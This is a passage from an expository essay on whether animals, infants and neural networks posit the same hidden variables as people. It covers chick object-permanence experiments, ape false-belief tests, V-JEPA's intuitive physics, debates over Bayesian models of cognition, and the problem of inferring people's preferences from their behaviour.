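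A complete list of the flips does not qualify, because neither half of the flips reveals what happened in the other. The fact that the coin favours heads also does not qualify. Either half would almost certainly reveal that fact, but someone who knows it can still use one half to predict the other. If they know only that the coin favours heads, and then see 90% heads in the first half, they should expect about 90% in the second.

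Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts, and each has a latent variable that accounts for everything connecting them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of working out her variable from Bob's, whatever his is, only if hers is natural. If she can work out her variable from either part alone, it is information that the parts share, and Bob's variable must contain all such information. If she could not work it out from the first part, Bob might use that part as his variable, and then she could not work hers out from his. The proof also covers approximate cases.

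This guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob already agree about how to divide the system into parts. Bob may also remember every flip and never calculate the bias. Alice's variable can then be recovered from his model, but he doesn't use it in his thinking. The theorem therefore shows when translation is possible, but not which concepts a learner will use. *Natural Abstractions*, a review that formally proved some of Wentworth's earlier results, also criticised the programme's progress and methods.

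Even people can develop very different concepts for the same task. When traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia sail between two islands, they imagine a third and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this third island was a place to land in an emergency, though the navigators sometimes made it up. Such differences are compatible with the hypothesis if there are many good ways to summarize the world and each community uses only some of them. But the more ways there are, the less likely an outsider is to use the same ones we do.

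Other animals provide a way to test the hypothesis. The argument from animals has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Other species posit the same variables as people.
2. They came to do so independently.
3. The world's structure therefore favours those variables.

### Chicks and hidden objects

Newly hatched chicks are good subjects because they can walk almost at once, and researchers can control everything they see. They also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous object they encounter, usually their mother. Regolin and Vallortigara (1995), in *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks*, reared each chick alone with a red cardboard triangle. On the third day, the researchers put each chick in a cage with a different figure at each end and measured how long it spent near each figure.

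In one test, 44 chicks saw two red triangles. A black bar covered the middle of one, while the other had a gap in the middle and a black bar elsewhere. Both figures had the same amount of red and black, but the chicks spent more time near the covered triangle. In another experiment, 29 chicks raised with a partly covered triangle later preferred a complete triangle to a broken one. Thirty chicks raised with only the visible pieces preferred the broken one, so the chicks did not simply like whole shapes or larger areas of red.

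Chicks therefore seem to posit a hidden connection, as 4-month-old infants do with the rod behind the block. Infants did so only when the ends of the rod moved together, whereas the chicks' triangles were still. Two species may posit the same variable but infer it from different evidence.

Chicks also look for objects that have completely disappeared. In *Detour behaviour in the domestic chick* (Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin, 1995), chicks aged 2 and 6 days went to the correct one of two screens to find a ball they had imprinted on. When the hidden object was a mealworm, they chose between the screens at random unless another chick was with them. Perhaps a chick on its own is too anxious to hunt. As with infants, a failure may be weak evidence about what the animal represents.

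A chick could find the ball by going to where it last saw it, without representing the hidden ball. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) describes an experiment by Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara that this strategy would not explain. Chicks that had never seen one object hide another expected the object they had imprinted on to be behind a screen large enough to conceal it, rather than behind a smaller one. But chicks find it harder to predict where a ball will stop from the direction it was moving before it disappeared, according to the review *Thinking chickens*.

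### Growing up where objects teleport

Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, used a video-game engine to control what chicks saw from the moment they hatched. Eight chicks spent four days with one virtual object that was never hidden. The researchers then tested each chick more than 700 times. In some trials, the object moved behind one of two screens, and in others, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it out of sight to one side. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time by the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven did so when the screen had moved. A chick that returned to where it had last seen the object would have failed the second, harder kind of trial, though one that followed the screen covering the object could have passed.

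In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where an object always came out from behind the screen it had gone behind. Another four grew up in a world where it always came out from behind the other screen, as if it had teleported, and they saw this happen thousands of times. Yet in the test, all eight spent more time by the screen the object had gone behind.

Each group was small, but every chick gave the same result. Four days of contrary evidence did not change the behavior of the chicks from the teleporting world, though it is unclear why. They may have thought the object was still behind the first screen, or they may have had a fixed habit of waiting where a companion disappeared.

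### Monkeys, apes and goals

There is less evidence that other species posit goals. Visually inexperienced chicks prefer objects that start moving by themselves to objects that move only when something hits them, as Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010) found in *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*. This preference could help them find their mother, but it doesn't show that they posit goals, because an object can move by itself without having one.

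In 2008, Magali Rochat and colleagues gave macaques a test like the one with the needless jump. The monkeys watched a person reach over a barrier for an object. Once the barrier was gone, they looked longer when the person made the same curved reach than when the person reached straight for the object, which suggests they expected the straight reach. They showed no such expectation when the movement was unlike anything monkeys do, so they may have relied on their own experience of reaching rather than on a general idea of a goal. Three-month-old infants, by contrast, expected efficient reaches before they could reach for things themselves.

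In a 2007 study, Justin Wood, who later ran the experiments with virtual worlds, tested tamarins, macaques and chimpanzees with Marc Hauser and others. A person touched one of two containers with an elbow. The animals tended to approach that container if the person's hands were full, but not if they were free. As with the infants who copied a woman's use of her forehead only when her hands were free, the result depended on whether the person had an easier way to act. Gaps in the records of the macaque experiment later raised doubts about it, but Wood and Hauser repeated it and reported the same result in 2011.

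### Apes and false beliefs

In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed about 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans an adapted version of the film test for toddlers. In one film, a person in an ape costume hid a stolen stone in one of two boxes while its owner watched. When the owner left, the thief moved the stone to the other box and then took it away. Of the 22 apes that looked at either box, 17 looked first at the one where the owner would expect the stone to be. Random looking would produce a result this lopsided about once in 60 experiments. In another film, about two-thirds of the apes that looked at either hiding place looked first at the correct one.

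The apes might have followed a rule that people search where they last saw something. In 2019, Kano and colleagues tested this with a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some apes had learned up close that they could see through it, and others had learned that they could not. All the apes then saw the same film, in which someone went behind the barrier while an object moved. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque expected the person to search where the object had been before it moved. The apes must at least have used their own experience of the barrier to work out what the person could see.

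This evidence is ingenious, but it relies on the same measure that repeatedly failed with toddlers, so other teams need to replicate it. The results for monkeys conflict. In a 2011 study by Drew Marticorena, Laurie Santos and colleagues, macaques looked longer when a person who knew where an object was searched in the wrong place. When the person had a false belief, the monkeys had no clear expectation. They may keep track of what others know without positing beliefs, as Powell and colleagues suggested for 18-month-olds. But in 2020, Hayashi and colleagues gave macaques a film test like the one for apes and reported that the monkeys' eye movements anticipated what a person with a false belief would do.

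### Apes, monkeys and kinds

In 2008, Natacha Mendes, Hannes Rakoczy and Josep Call reported that great apes reached into a box again more often when they found a different kind of food from the one they had seen go in, apparently looking for the original food. The apes had no words for the foods, so the nouns that might help infants with the duck and the ball cannot be necessary for this kind of search. But the foods also looked different, and an ape might have been searching for something with the missing colour or shape.

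Webb Phillips, Maya Shankar and Santos (2010) came closer to testing essentialism. Macaques watched a person disguise one fruit as another, for instance by putting a coconut's exterior over an apple. The person then pretended to put a piece of the inner fruit into a box. The monkeys searched the box longer if the piece they found did not match the inner fruit. Trix Cacchione and colleagues later found that great apes could also see past such disguises, at least when the task demanded little memory.

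These animals evidently distinguish what something is like inside from how it looks, which is useful for eating fruit with a peel. The monkeys only had to remember that the object was an apple a moment ago, so they didn't need to believe that all apples share a property that makes them apples. A closer comparison would be with Edith the calf, whose future traits children predicted from her birth. These studies also don't show whether animals essentialise social groups or believe that another animal has a true self, which would be hard to test without language.

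### Shared ancestors

If chicks, macaques and people all posit lasting objects, they may have inherited this from a common ancestor rather than discovered it independently. Regolin and Vallortigara think that the vertebrate visual system probably evolved only once. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* likewise notes that birds and mammals process sensory information with homologous brain circuits, which share an evolutionary origin.

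The lines leading to people and chickens separated about 320 million years ago, and those leading to people and macaques less than 35 million years ago. Similarities between people and other primates are therefore particularly weak evidence of convergence, and similarities with more distant species are more informative. For example, bumblebees use the shape of an enclosure to find their way without training, and insect and vertebrate brains evolved mostly independently. Jumping spiders would also be a good test of whether distant species keep track of hidden objects. In experiments by Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson, spiders saw some prey and then took a detour that hid the prey from view. The spiders were less likely to continue their approach if the number of prey had changed when the prey came back into view.

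The similarities are still some evidence even if they were inherited. Fish that live in dark caves have often lost their eyes, because natural selection does not preserve what an animal no longer needs. If birds and mammals have both kept a system for representing hidden objects for 320 million years, the system has probably been useful to both. But it may be useful only to creatures of roughly their size that need to find food and follow their mothers.

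### What does "innate" mean?

Spelke holds that core systems are innate, meaning that they function before a child could have learned from the things those systems represent. The psychologists David Moore and David Lewkowicz object that the division between nature and nurture is biologically implausible. In their view, every trait develops through interactions among genes, cells and surroundings, so calling an ability innate leaves its development unexplained.

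Ducklings prefer the calls of their own species as soon as they hatch, but this preference depends on having heard their own calls inside the egg. Expectations about objects may develop in a similar way. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retinas. Wood and colleagues point out that each wave holds together and moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. They suggest that these waves train the brain to expect lasting objects, and that this expectation then becomes hard to change.

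Experience after hatching also affects how chicks perceive objects. Chicks that grow up with an object that visibly jumps from place to place do badly on later tests with hidden objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks could recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Researchers have not settled which experiences chicks need. An earlier study found that chicks preferred slowly rotating objects, which seemed to support the idea that they need to see slow movement. But Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, found either no preference or a preference for fast rotation.

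The experiments with reared chicks support Spelke's claim that an animal does not need to see objects disappear and come back in order to search for a hidden one. They also support Moore and Lewkowicz, because the ability still depends on activity before hatching and on what the chick sees afterwards. The same test cannot show whether human newborns have this ability, because a newborn cannot walk behind a screen to look for something.

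The chicks' expectation also did not come from their own learning, because a different rule would have predicted events better in the teleporting world, yet they didn't adopt it. If the world's structure favours lasting objects, it must have shaped the chicks' expectation mainly through evolution. To find out whether a learner would arrive at the same variable from experience alone, we need a learner with no evolutionary history.

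### Networks that watch videos

A neural network starts with random settings and adjusts them to fit its training data. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) studies V-JEPA, a network from the technology company Meta. V-JEPA is trained on videos with some regions missing, without labels that identify objects. It learns to predict an abstract description of the missing regions rather than their exact pixels.

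The researchers adapted the violation-of-expectation method for V-JEPA. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measured the difference between what it predicted and what happened. The network got a pair right if this error was larger for the impossible video. The best version got 98% of pairs right on a test called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each test. The table shows results for a smaller version.

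| What the impossible video violated | Test | Trained networks | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects continue to exist | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Objects continue to exist | InfLevel | 72% | 53% |
| Objects need support | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Objects keep their direction of motion | GRASP | 62% | 54% |

Training did not reliably help with solidity or collisions. Still, a network that had seen only 128 hours of unique video did better than chance on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues concluded that learners can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge, but their results don't show that infants or chicks acquire it this way.

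Later results are less encouraging. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. The trained network scored 50% on IntPhys 2, a harder test with more realistic scenes. Three other networks, including one trained on more than a million hours of video, scored between 52% and 54%, while people scored 96%.

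A high score may not mean that a network represents hidden objects, either. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that tests usually average the prediction error over large parts of a video, so the error may come from something other than the impossible event. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) instead examined what V-JEPA 2 predicted for the exact region where an object was hidden. One version of the network scored 84% on IntPhys, but its predictions kept a hidden ball only briefly. When a moving ball disappeared from view, this version's prediction was closer to a scene with the ball than to one without it in 92% of cases, and about a quarter of a second later this figure was zero.

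Xie and Alanwar then gave the network a little extra training on artificial scenes in which a ball entered a box. Before this training, the network predicted in 5% of cases that the ball would still be there when the box opened. Afterward, it did so in 100%. Its IntPhys score rose to 93%, but similar training without boxes also raised the score, so the test was evidently a poor measure of whether the network represented hidden objects. What the network learned also depended on which parts of the video the researchers hid during training. With one method, the network learned that a hidden object stays where it was last seen, but not that a moving object keeps moving.

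These findings suggest that learners can acquire the expectation that objects persist, but that prediction alone does not guarantee it. It is also unclear how independent of people the networks are, because people filmed the training videos and tend to point cameras at whole objects and keep them in view. Footage from a camera worn by a child is also selective, because the child turns towards things that interest her. Among single sources of training video, Garrido and colleagues got their best results with tutorials and results close to chance with short clips of hand movements, although the tutorial collection was also much larger.

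More capable AI systems would be worse evidence of convergence if they had learned from text, because text already contains people's names for objects, goals and beliefs. A better test would be to train networks on footage from cameras pointed in random directions and check whether the networks still divide the scene into objects.

### Which variables an outsider might share

The case for convergence is strongest for objects. Chicks and infants both seem to represent hidden objects, and some networks learn to do so. Objects also come close to meeting the conditions for a natural latent. We can tell from either half of a moving bicycle where the bicycle is and how fast it is going. Once we know this, we learn little more about where the back wheel is by looking at the front wheel.

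Goals could meet the conditions too. For example, each half of a woman's walk may indicate that she is heading for the bus stop. But most of the evidence that animals posit goals comes from primates, our close relatives, and some of it may reflect the animals' own experience of reaching. The evidence that they posit beliefs is weaker still, because apes and macaques have passed only a few tests of false belief, and the results for macaques conflict.

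An alien zoologist would probably form a category similar to our category of tigers, because teeth, stripes and blood each indicate that an animal is a tiger. It would not need to suppose that every tiger also has an essence, a hidden property that makes it a tiger, because this would not improve its predictions. The alien would be even less likely to posit essences for social groups. The adopted Mongol child's ancestry and customs point to different groups, and an outsider could represent both facts without deciding which group she really belonged to.

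The true self is the least promising case, because people's conclusions about it depend partly on their own values. An outsider would have to study a man's friends, as well as his behaviour, to work out what they think he wants deep down.

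## Are the variables in the models really in the mind?

A physicist can predict where a good fielder will run by calculating where the ball will land. But if the fielder runs so that the ball seems to rise at a steady rate, she will reach that spot when the ball does, without calculating where it is. The physicist's model has a variable for the landing point and predicts her behaviour well, but her mind may have no such variable.

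The same could be true of the models of towers and aliens. A model with a variable for a block's weight or an alien's goal can match people's judgments even if people represent neither. This matters when we want to learn what people value. Suppose a man always buys the same shoes as his brother, who happens to choose durable ones. An economist could predict the man's purchases by assuming that he values durability. But a helper who trusted this model might buy him a more durable pair that his brother disliked, and the man would not want them.

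### Three levels of explanation

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain how a mind or machine works:

- computational: what problem it solves, and what would count as a good solution;
- algorithmic: what representations and steps it uses;
- implementation: what physical parts carry out those steps.

When a shopkeeper adds up a bill, the rules of arithmetic belong to the computational level. Her habit of carrying digits from one column to the next belongs to the algorithmic level, and her brain or abacus belongs to the implementation level.

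Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) argue in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that most Bayesian models of the mind are computational. On this modest reading, a model describes the problem people face and its ideal solution. The paper compares such models to aerodynamics, which helps explain how birds fly without describing their bones and muscles. People whose answers match the model's must somehow get close to the ideal solution, but they need not calculate it, and often they couldn't. For example, people have about 1,000 kinds of smell receptor and recognise between 1,000 and 10,000 odours, so exact inference from every possible pattern of receptor activity is not feasible.

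In 2010, Shi and colleagues showed that people could approximate some Bayesian models just by remembering examples. Suppose a doctor remembers 20 patients, 4 of whom had an infection. Three of those 4 had a fever, and so did 2 of the other 16. When a new patient comes in with a fever, she thinks of the five feverish patients, three of whom were infected, and puts the chance of infection at 60%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

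(0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.8) = 0.6

The doctor used memory and similarity, without a prior or a likelihood, but she still needed to remember which patients had been infected. People can therefore posit a latent variable, such as infection, without doing Bayesian arithmetic, so evidence that they do not do the arithmetic does not show that they do not posit the variable.

### Priors chosen after the fact

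In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, the view that we can explain much of the mind by studying people's tasks and surroundings, with little attention to mechanisms. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied that nobody holds this view, and that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms, representations and, ultimately, neural circuits.

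*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) makes a different criticism, that researchers can adjust a Bayesian model's priors, likelihoods and utilities until it fits almost any result. Suppose a tower is four times as likely to stand with a heavy red block as with a light one. If someone sees it standing and gives an 80% chance that the block is heavy, a researcher can infer that she started at 50%. If she says 50%, the researcher can infer that she started at 20%. The researcher can find a prior that fits whatever she says, so a single judgment cannot test the model.

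One of Bowers and Davis's examples is the illusion that objects move more slowly when they are hard to see. A 2002 model explained it by assuming that people expect most things to move slowly, and rely more on this expectation when they can't see well. Its creators admitted that they had no direct evidence for the assumption. Other researchers later found that people often overestimate the speed of fast objects in poor viewing conditions. Defenders of the Bayesian approach answered that a prior could fit such results too if its probability rose again at high speeds.

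Utilities can be just as flexible. Goalkeepers save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball is going, but they usually jump early. One team of researchers argued that this is optimal because a goalkeeper feels worse about letting in a goal when he has stood still. That is plausible, but if goalkeepers had waited, the researchers could have called that optimal as well.

Griffiths and colleagues replied that a framework is different from the models built within it. No experiment can refute the Bayesian framework, but the same is true of the germ theory of disease. But an experiment can refute a particular model, such as one with a fixed prior. They added that other kinds of model, such as neural networks, have just as many adjustable parts, and that Bayesian models make theirs easier to see. Researchers can also measure priors separately, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did in 2006 when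 they tested people's predictions against the real distributions of the quantities involved.

In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), Bowers and Davis said their point was that a different set of priors might fit the same data equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one set. They said they had never claimed that Bayesian models were more flexible than others. They also doubted that the modest reading would have caused so much excitement. Many articles do seem to make claims about how the mind or brain computes.

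Both sides are partly right, and some models are less open to the criticism than others. Battaglia and colleagues chose the amount of noise in their physics engine to fit one experiment, then kept it for several others, so the later experiments were a real test of the model. The models of goal inference are more open to the criticism, because Baker and colleagues needed different kinds of goal to explain different experiments. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* argues that researchers' choices of task and of model are serious weaknesses in this field.

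But stricter testing would not settle whether the variables are in people's minds. The physicist could predict a thousand catches without changing any settings, and the fielder might still not know where any of the balls would land. To find out, researchers need evidence of what happens between seeing a scene and making a judgment.

### Looking where a ball never went

Eye movements are one source of evidence on whether the variables in the models are in the mind. According to the counterfactual simulation model, people decide whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate by working out where B would have gone without A. If they do, they might look along that path, even though B never takes it.

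Gerstenberg and colleagues showed everyone the same 18 clips of colliding balls while tracking their eye movements. They analysed the 30 participants with the most complete recordings, 10 for each of three questions. The table shows how many of these participants' rapid eye movements before the collision landed near the path ball B would have taken without ball A.

| What participants had to judge | Eye movements to B's path without A |
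|---|---|
| Whether B would have gone through the gate without A | 22% |
| Whether A caused B to go through or prevented it | 23% |
| Whether B went through the middle of the gate or missed it completely | 6% |

People asked about causes looked along B's hypothetical path as often as people asked what would have happened without A, even though the question about causes did not mention that. They looked there more when B would only just have scored or missed, which is when the answer is hardest to work out. Among the 10 people who judged causes, the model better predicted the judgments of those who looked there more (a correlation of 0.79).

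These eye movements came before the collision, so people may have been predicting B's path rather than imagining an alternative to what had happened. The researchers answer that participants knew what they would have to judge, and that it made sense to work out B's path while they could still see B approaching. A second analysis covered the rest of each clip and found a similar difference between the questions. This result is less clear, because after the collision A often rolled along the path B would have taken.

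Either way, people who judged causes worked out something that was not on the screen, which is good evidence that they represent B's hypothetical path. It is weaker evidence that they use a mental physics engine, since they could have extended the path by eye.

### An object's weight in the brain

Brain scans can test whether people represent a hidden property even when they have no reason to look anywhere in particular. *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain* (Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher, 2019) studied frontal and parietal brain regions that are more active when people judge which way a tower of blocks will fall than when they judge the blocks' colours.

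Participants in the first experiment watched solid shapes fall into water, drop onto a pillow or sit in the blast of a hairdryer. Each shape came in a 45-gram and a 90-gram version that looked identical, so only its behaviour revealed its weight. The researchers trained a program called a classifier to tell heavy shapes from light ones using brain activity from two of the scenes, then tested it on the third. Heavy shapes caused more movement than light ones in the water and on the pillow, but less in front of the hairdryer, so a classifier that had learned only to detect movement would have failed.

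In the second experiment, six new participants watched the same clips and judged weight in some blocks of trials and colour in others. In the third, objects made of aluminium, cardboard, cork or Lego slid down a ramp into half a ping-pong ball. Participants predicted whether the ball would cross a line, and nobody asked them about weight.

| What participants judged | Participants | What was new in the classifier's test | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
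|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6 | The scene | 64% |
| Weight | 6 | The scene | 63% |
| Colour (same people as in the row above) | 6 | The scene | 61% |
| Whether the ball would cross the line | 20 | The object's material and friction | 60% |

The classifier could not identify an object's colour from these regions even when participants were judging colour, so the regions don't simply carry whatever information the task requires. The classifier also could not have relied on finger movements, because participants swapped response buttons halfway through.

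The accuracies are low, and three of the four were only just statistically significant. But the effect appeared in three experiments and in 31 of the 32 participants. This suggests that people represent something like weight that stays the same across a splash, a fall and a collision. Schwettmann and colleagues see this as support for a physics engine, which would need weight as an input. But a person who used simple rules, such as "heavy things make a bigger splash", would also need to represent weight.

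### What decoding cannot show

Researchers can read information from a brain region, which they call decoding, but this doesn't show that the brain uses it. Similarly, an inspector could work out from a restaurant's bins whether lobster was on the menu, even though the cooks don't use the bins to decide what to cook. In 2014, researchers decoded weight from a different part of the brain, the visual areas that help people recognise objects, while participants were planning to lift things. Yet a patient with damage to some of these areas on both sides of the brain could still judge weight. As of 2020, researchers still disagreed about which regions process weight first, according to Fairchild and Snow's *How the brain represents mass*.

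A classifier that separates heavy objects from light ones doesn't show that the brain keeps a number for each object's weight, as a physics engine would. The brain may only sort objects into heavy and light.

Similar questions arise about beliefs and intentions. The right temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the ear, is more active when people think about what others believe. In 2013, Jorie Koster-Hale, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues reported that its pattern of activity differed between stories about deliberate harm and stories about accidents. People whose patterns differed more also drew a sharper moral distinction between the two. The researchers did not find this difference in activity patterns in autistic adults.

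To test whether the brain uses such information, researchers have to interfere with it. In 2010, Liane Young and colleagues disrupted activity in this region with magnetic pulses. People then judged failed attempts to harm someone less harshly, as if the attacker's intention counted for less. This result goes beyond decoding because disrupting the region changed people's judgments. However, the region also responds when people shift their attention, so the pulses may have disrupted more than reasoning about beliefs and intentions.

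### Tea, coffee and simplicity

Sometimes two accounts of a person's mind predict exactly the same behaviour. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Suppose Anna orders tea every morning and never orders coffee. Here are two explanations:

- Tea is worth 1 to her and coffee −1, and she always picks the best option.
- Tea is worth −1 to her and coffee 1, and she always picks the worst option.

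No order she places will distinguish between the first two possibilities. A third is that she wants nothing and orders tea out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person as a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows everything the person would do in every situation knows only the result, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. In particular, if −p is the planner that does the opposite of p, then

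(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The same problem arises with the man who wants to stop gambling but visits a betting shop every Friday. Watching him longer would help only if the observer already knew something about how his desires lead to actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out the perverse account of Anna as needlessly complicated if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. The perverse account is just the sensible one with two minus signs added. The account on which Anna wants nothing is among the simplest, since it is little more than a list of what she does.

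They also argue that a realistic account would be much longer, because it would have to describe people's biases precisely. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and a realistic account would have to include the fact that this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They do not prove this part of their case, and the whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the true account could be the shortest.

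### Assumptions that people share

In practice, nobody thinks that Anna hates tea. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how rational they are, and that people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Experiments with infants suggest where one such assumption might come from. By about 3 months, infants seem to expect people to reach for things efficiently, at least in simple cases, and this expectation already rules out the idea that people always choose the worst option.

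Shared assumptions explain why people agree about Anna, but they don't guarantee that people are right, since everyone could be making the same mistake. We have some independent reason to trust the assumption in her case, because each of us knows what it is like to order a drink we want, and her mind is probably similar to ours.

This reasoning works less well for the gambler, since people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Asking the gambler himself may not settle the matter either, because people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

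Evidence about mental processes could help, because the proof assumes that an observer sees only behaviour. If a scan showed that Anna's brain compared the two drinks each morning, she would not be acting from sheer habit. But if one signal was stronger for tea, we would still need a reason to call it liking rather than dread. We might check whether the same signal rose when she was in pain or when she was with friends, but we would have to make another assumption, that people generally like their friends and dislike pain. This is a very safe assumption, but it is about what people value, so the scan alone could not supply it.

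### Predicting choices without naming variables

A model can also predict what people do without anyone specifying goals, beliefs or weights. Binz, Akata and colleagues built one in *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They took Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment.

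One of these experiments is the two-step task. In a common version, a player chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other ship's planet, and the player may find treasure on either. Suppose the red ship takes her to the blue ship's usual planet, and she finds treasure there. She should switch to the blue ship if she has a model of where the ships go, but she will choose the red ship again if she just repeats whatever worked last time. Real players range from relying fully on such a model to only repeating what worked.

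According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's prediction error on this task was 0.51, so it typically gave a probability of about 60% to the choice a person made, compared with 50% for guessing. When Centaur played the game itself, it also reproduced the range of human strategies. But it has no explicit mechanism for working out where each ship is likely to go.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) concludes that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour, not of cognition. It argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought and could probably model any data with regular patterns, including data that did not come from people. If so, Centaur's success is not evidence that its inner workings resemble ours.

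This criticism is fair, but even without an explicit mechanism, Centaur may have developed a variable during training for where the ships go. Researchers would have to look for it much as they look for weight in the brain. They could try to decode each ship's usual destination from Centaur's internal activity, then alter that activity and see whether its choices changed accordingly. This would be easier than with a person, because they could record and change every part of the network.

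Even if Centaur had such a variable, people might solve the task another way. Centaur's predictions are still a useful benchmark. If a model with named variables predicts people's choices much less accurately than Centaur does, those variables must be leaving something out.

### Signs that a variable is real

If a model fits people's judgments well, that is a reason to look for its variables in the mind. Three further kinds of evidence would make it reasonable to call a variable real.

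If a variable is really in the mind, people should be able to use it in new tasks. A fielder who knows where the ball will land should be able to stand still and point to the spot. If she relies only on a rule for how to run, she should find this difficult. The classifier for weight passed a similar test when it learned from scenes with splashes and hairdryers and then worked on scenes with pillows.

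Researchers should also be able to change the variable on its own and see a change only in the judgments that depend on it. In the experiments on causes, for example, moving the brick changed where ball B would have gone without affecting what either ball did. For beliefs, a film can change what a person has seen while keeping the object in the same place.

Finally, the variable should leave a trace while people use it, such as a glance along a path or a pattern of brain activity. Response times could also provide evidence. If people simulate a ball's path step by step, they should take longer to judge longer paths.

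People can use a variable in one task but not in another. For example, people who can infer a block's weight sometimes ignore it when they judge whether a tower will stand, so it may be better to ask when people use a variable than whether they have it. A test that fails to detect a variable is also weaker evidence than one that detects it, because a brain scanner or an eye tracker can easily miss a variable that people use.

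The same tests apply to values. A helper could test whether the man who copies his brother cares about durability by offering him durable shoes that his brother dislikes. She could also check whether he prefers durable umbrellas, and watch whether he looks at the soles of shoes before he buys them. If he ignores the soles and phones his brother, she should look for a different variable.

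## What happens to posited variables and values when theories change

Some of the variables in a person's theories change or disappear during their lifetime. Children's ideas about life, matter and the earth change as they grow up, and adults sometimes learn that something they believed in does not exist. If someone's values refer to a variable that her new theory splits, merges with another or drops, it may be unclear what she should now want.

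### New facts and new concepts

Most learning adds facts without changing anyone's concepts. A girl who learns that whales breathe air has a new belief about whales, but she already had the concepts of whales, breathing and air. Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev (2016), in *Theories of Development*, distinguish this from conceptual change, which takes three forms:

- differentiation: one concept splits into two;
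- coalescence: two concepts merge into one;
- change of core: a different feature becomes central to a concept.

People can also drop a variable altogether, as chemists dropped phlogiston, a substance they once thought escaped from burning things.

The concept of a living thing changes in all three ways Carey describes. Preschoolers often say that the sun and the wind are alive, because they are active, and that plants are not. They also confuse being alive with being real or visible, and being dead with being inanimate. When Carey's daughter Eliza was 3, she said it was funny that statues are not alive but you can still see them. She said her grandfather was dead, and that was sad because the family would never see him again. Carey explained that statues, tables and chairs were never alive and so could not die. Eliza thought about this and said it was funny that tables and chairs are not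 alive and we can still see them.

At about 6 or 7, children usually develop what Carey and colleagues call a vitalist biology. In this theory, a body needs air, food and water, its parts work together to keep it alive, and it dies when they stop working. Children now distinguish "dead" from "inanimate" and group animals and plants together as living things. They also come to think of animals mainly as living bodies rather than as agents.

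If these concepts belong to one theory, they should change together. Children who know more about what organs do also understand death better, though this may be because some children just know more about everything. A teaching experiment provides stronger evidence. Lessons about organs improved children's understanding of death as much as their understanding of organs, although the lessons did not focus on death.

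Facts alone do not seem to produce the new theory. Johnson and Carey studied adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes severe intellectual disability but largely spares language and the ability to learn facts. These adults had the factual knowledge of typical 12-year-olds, but none showed the biological understanding of a typical 6-year-old.

Children's early concept of weight also splits, into weight and density. Adults know that a log can be heavier than a nail even though steel is heavier than wood, because the first comparison concerns weight and the second concerns density, or weight for a given volume. In 1985, Carol Smith, Susan Carey and Marianne Wiser reported that young children use a single concept for both. When asked which of two cylinders contained the heavier kind of metal, children tended to choose the one that weighed more.

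Children may also stretch an old theory to fit a new fact. In 1992, Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer asked 60 American first, third and fifth graders about the shape of the earth. Only 23 consistently described a sphere with people living all over its surface. Another 12 described a hollow ball with people on flat ground inside it, and 8 described two earths, a flat one that people live on and a round one in the sky. These children seem to have accepted that the earth is round without giving up the idea that the ground is flat. But Gavin Nobes and Georgia Panagiotaki later found that many adults also gave odd answers to similar questions, so some of the children may have been confused by the questions rather than mistaken about the earth's shape.

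### Old theories under new ones

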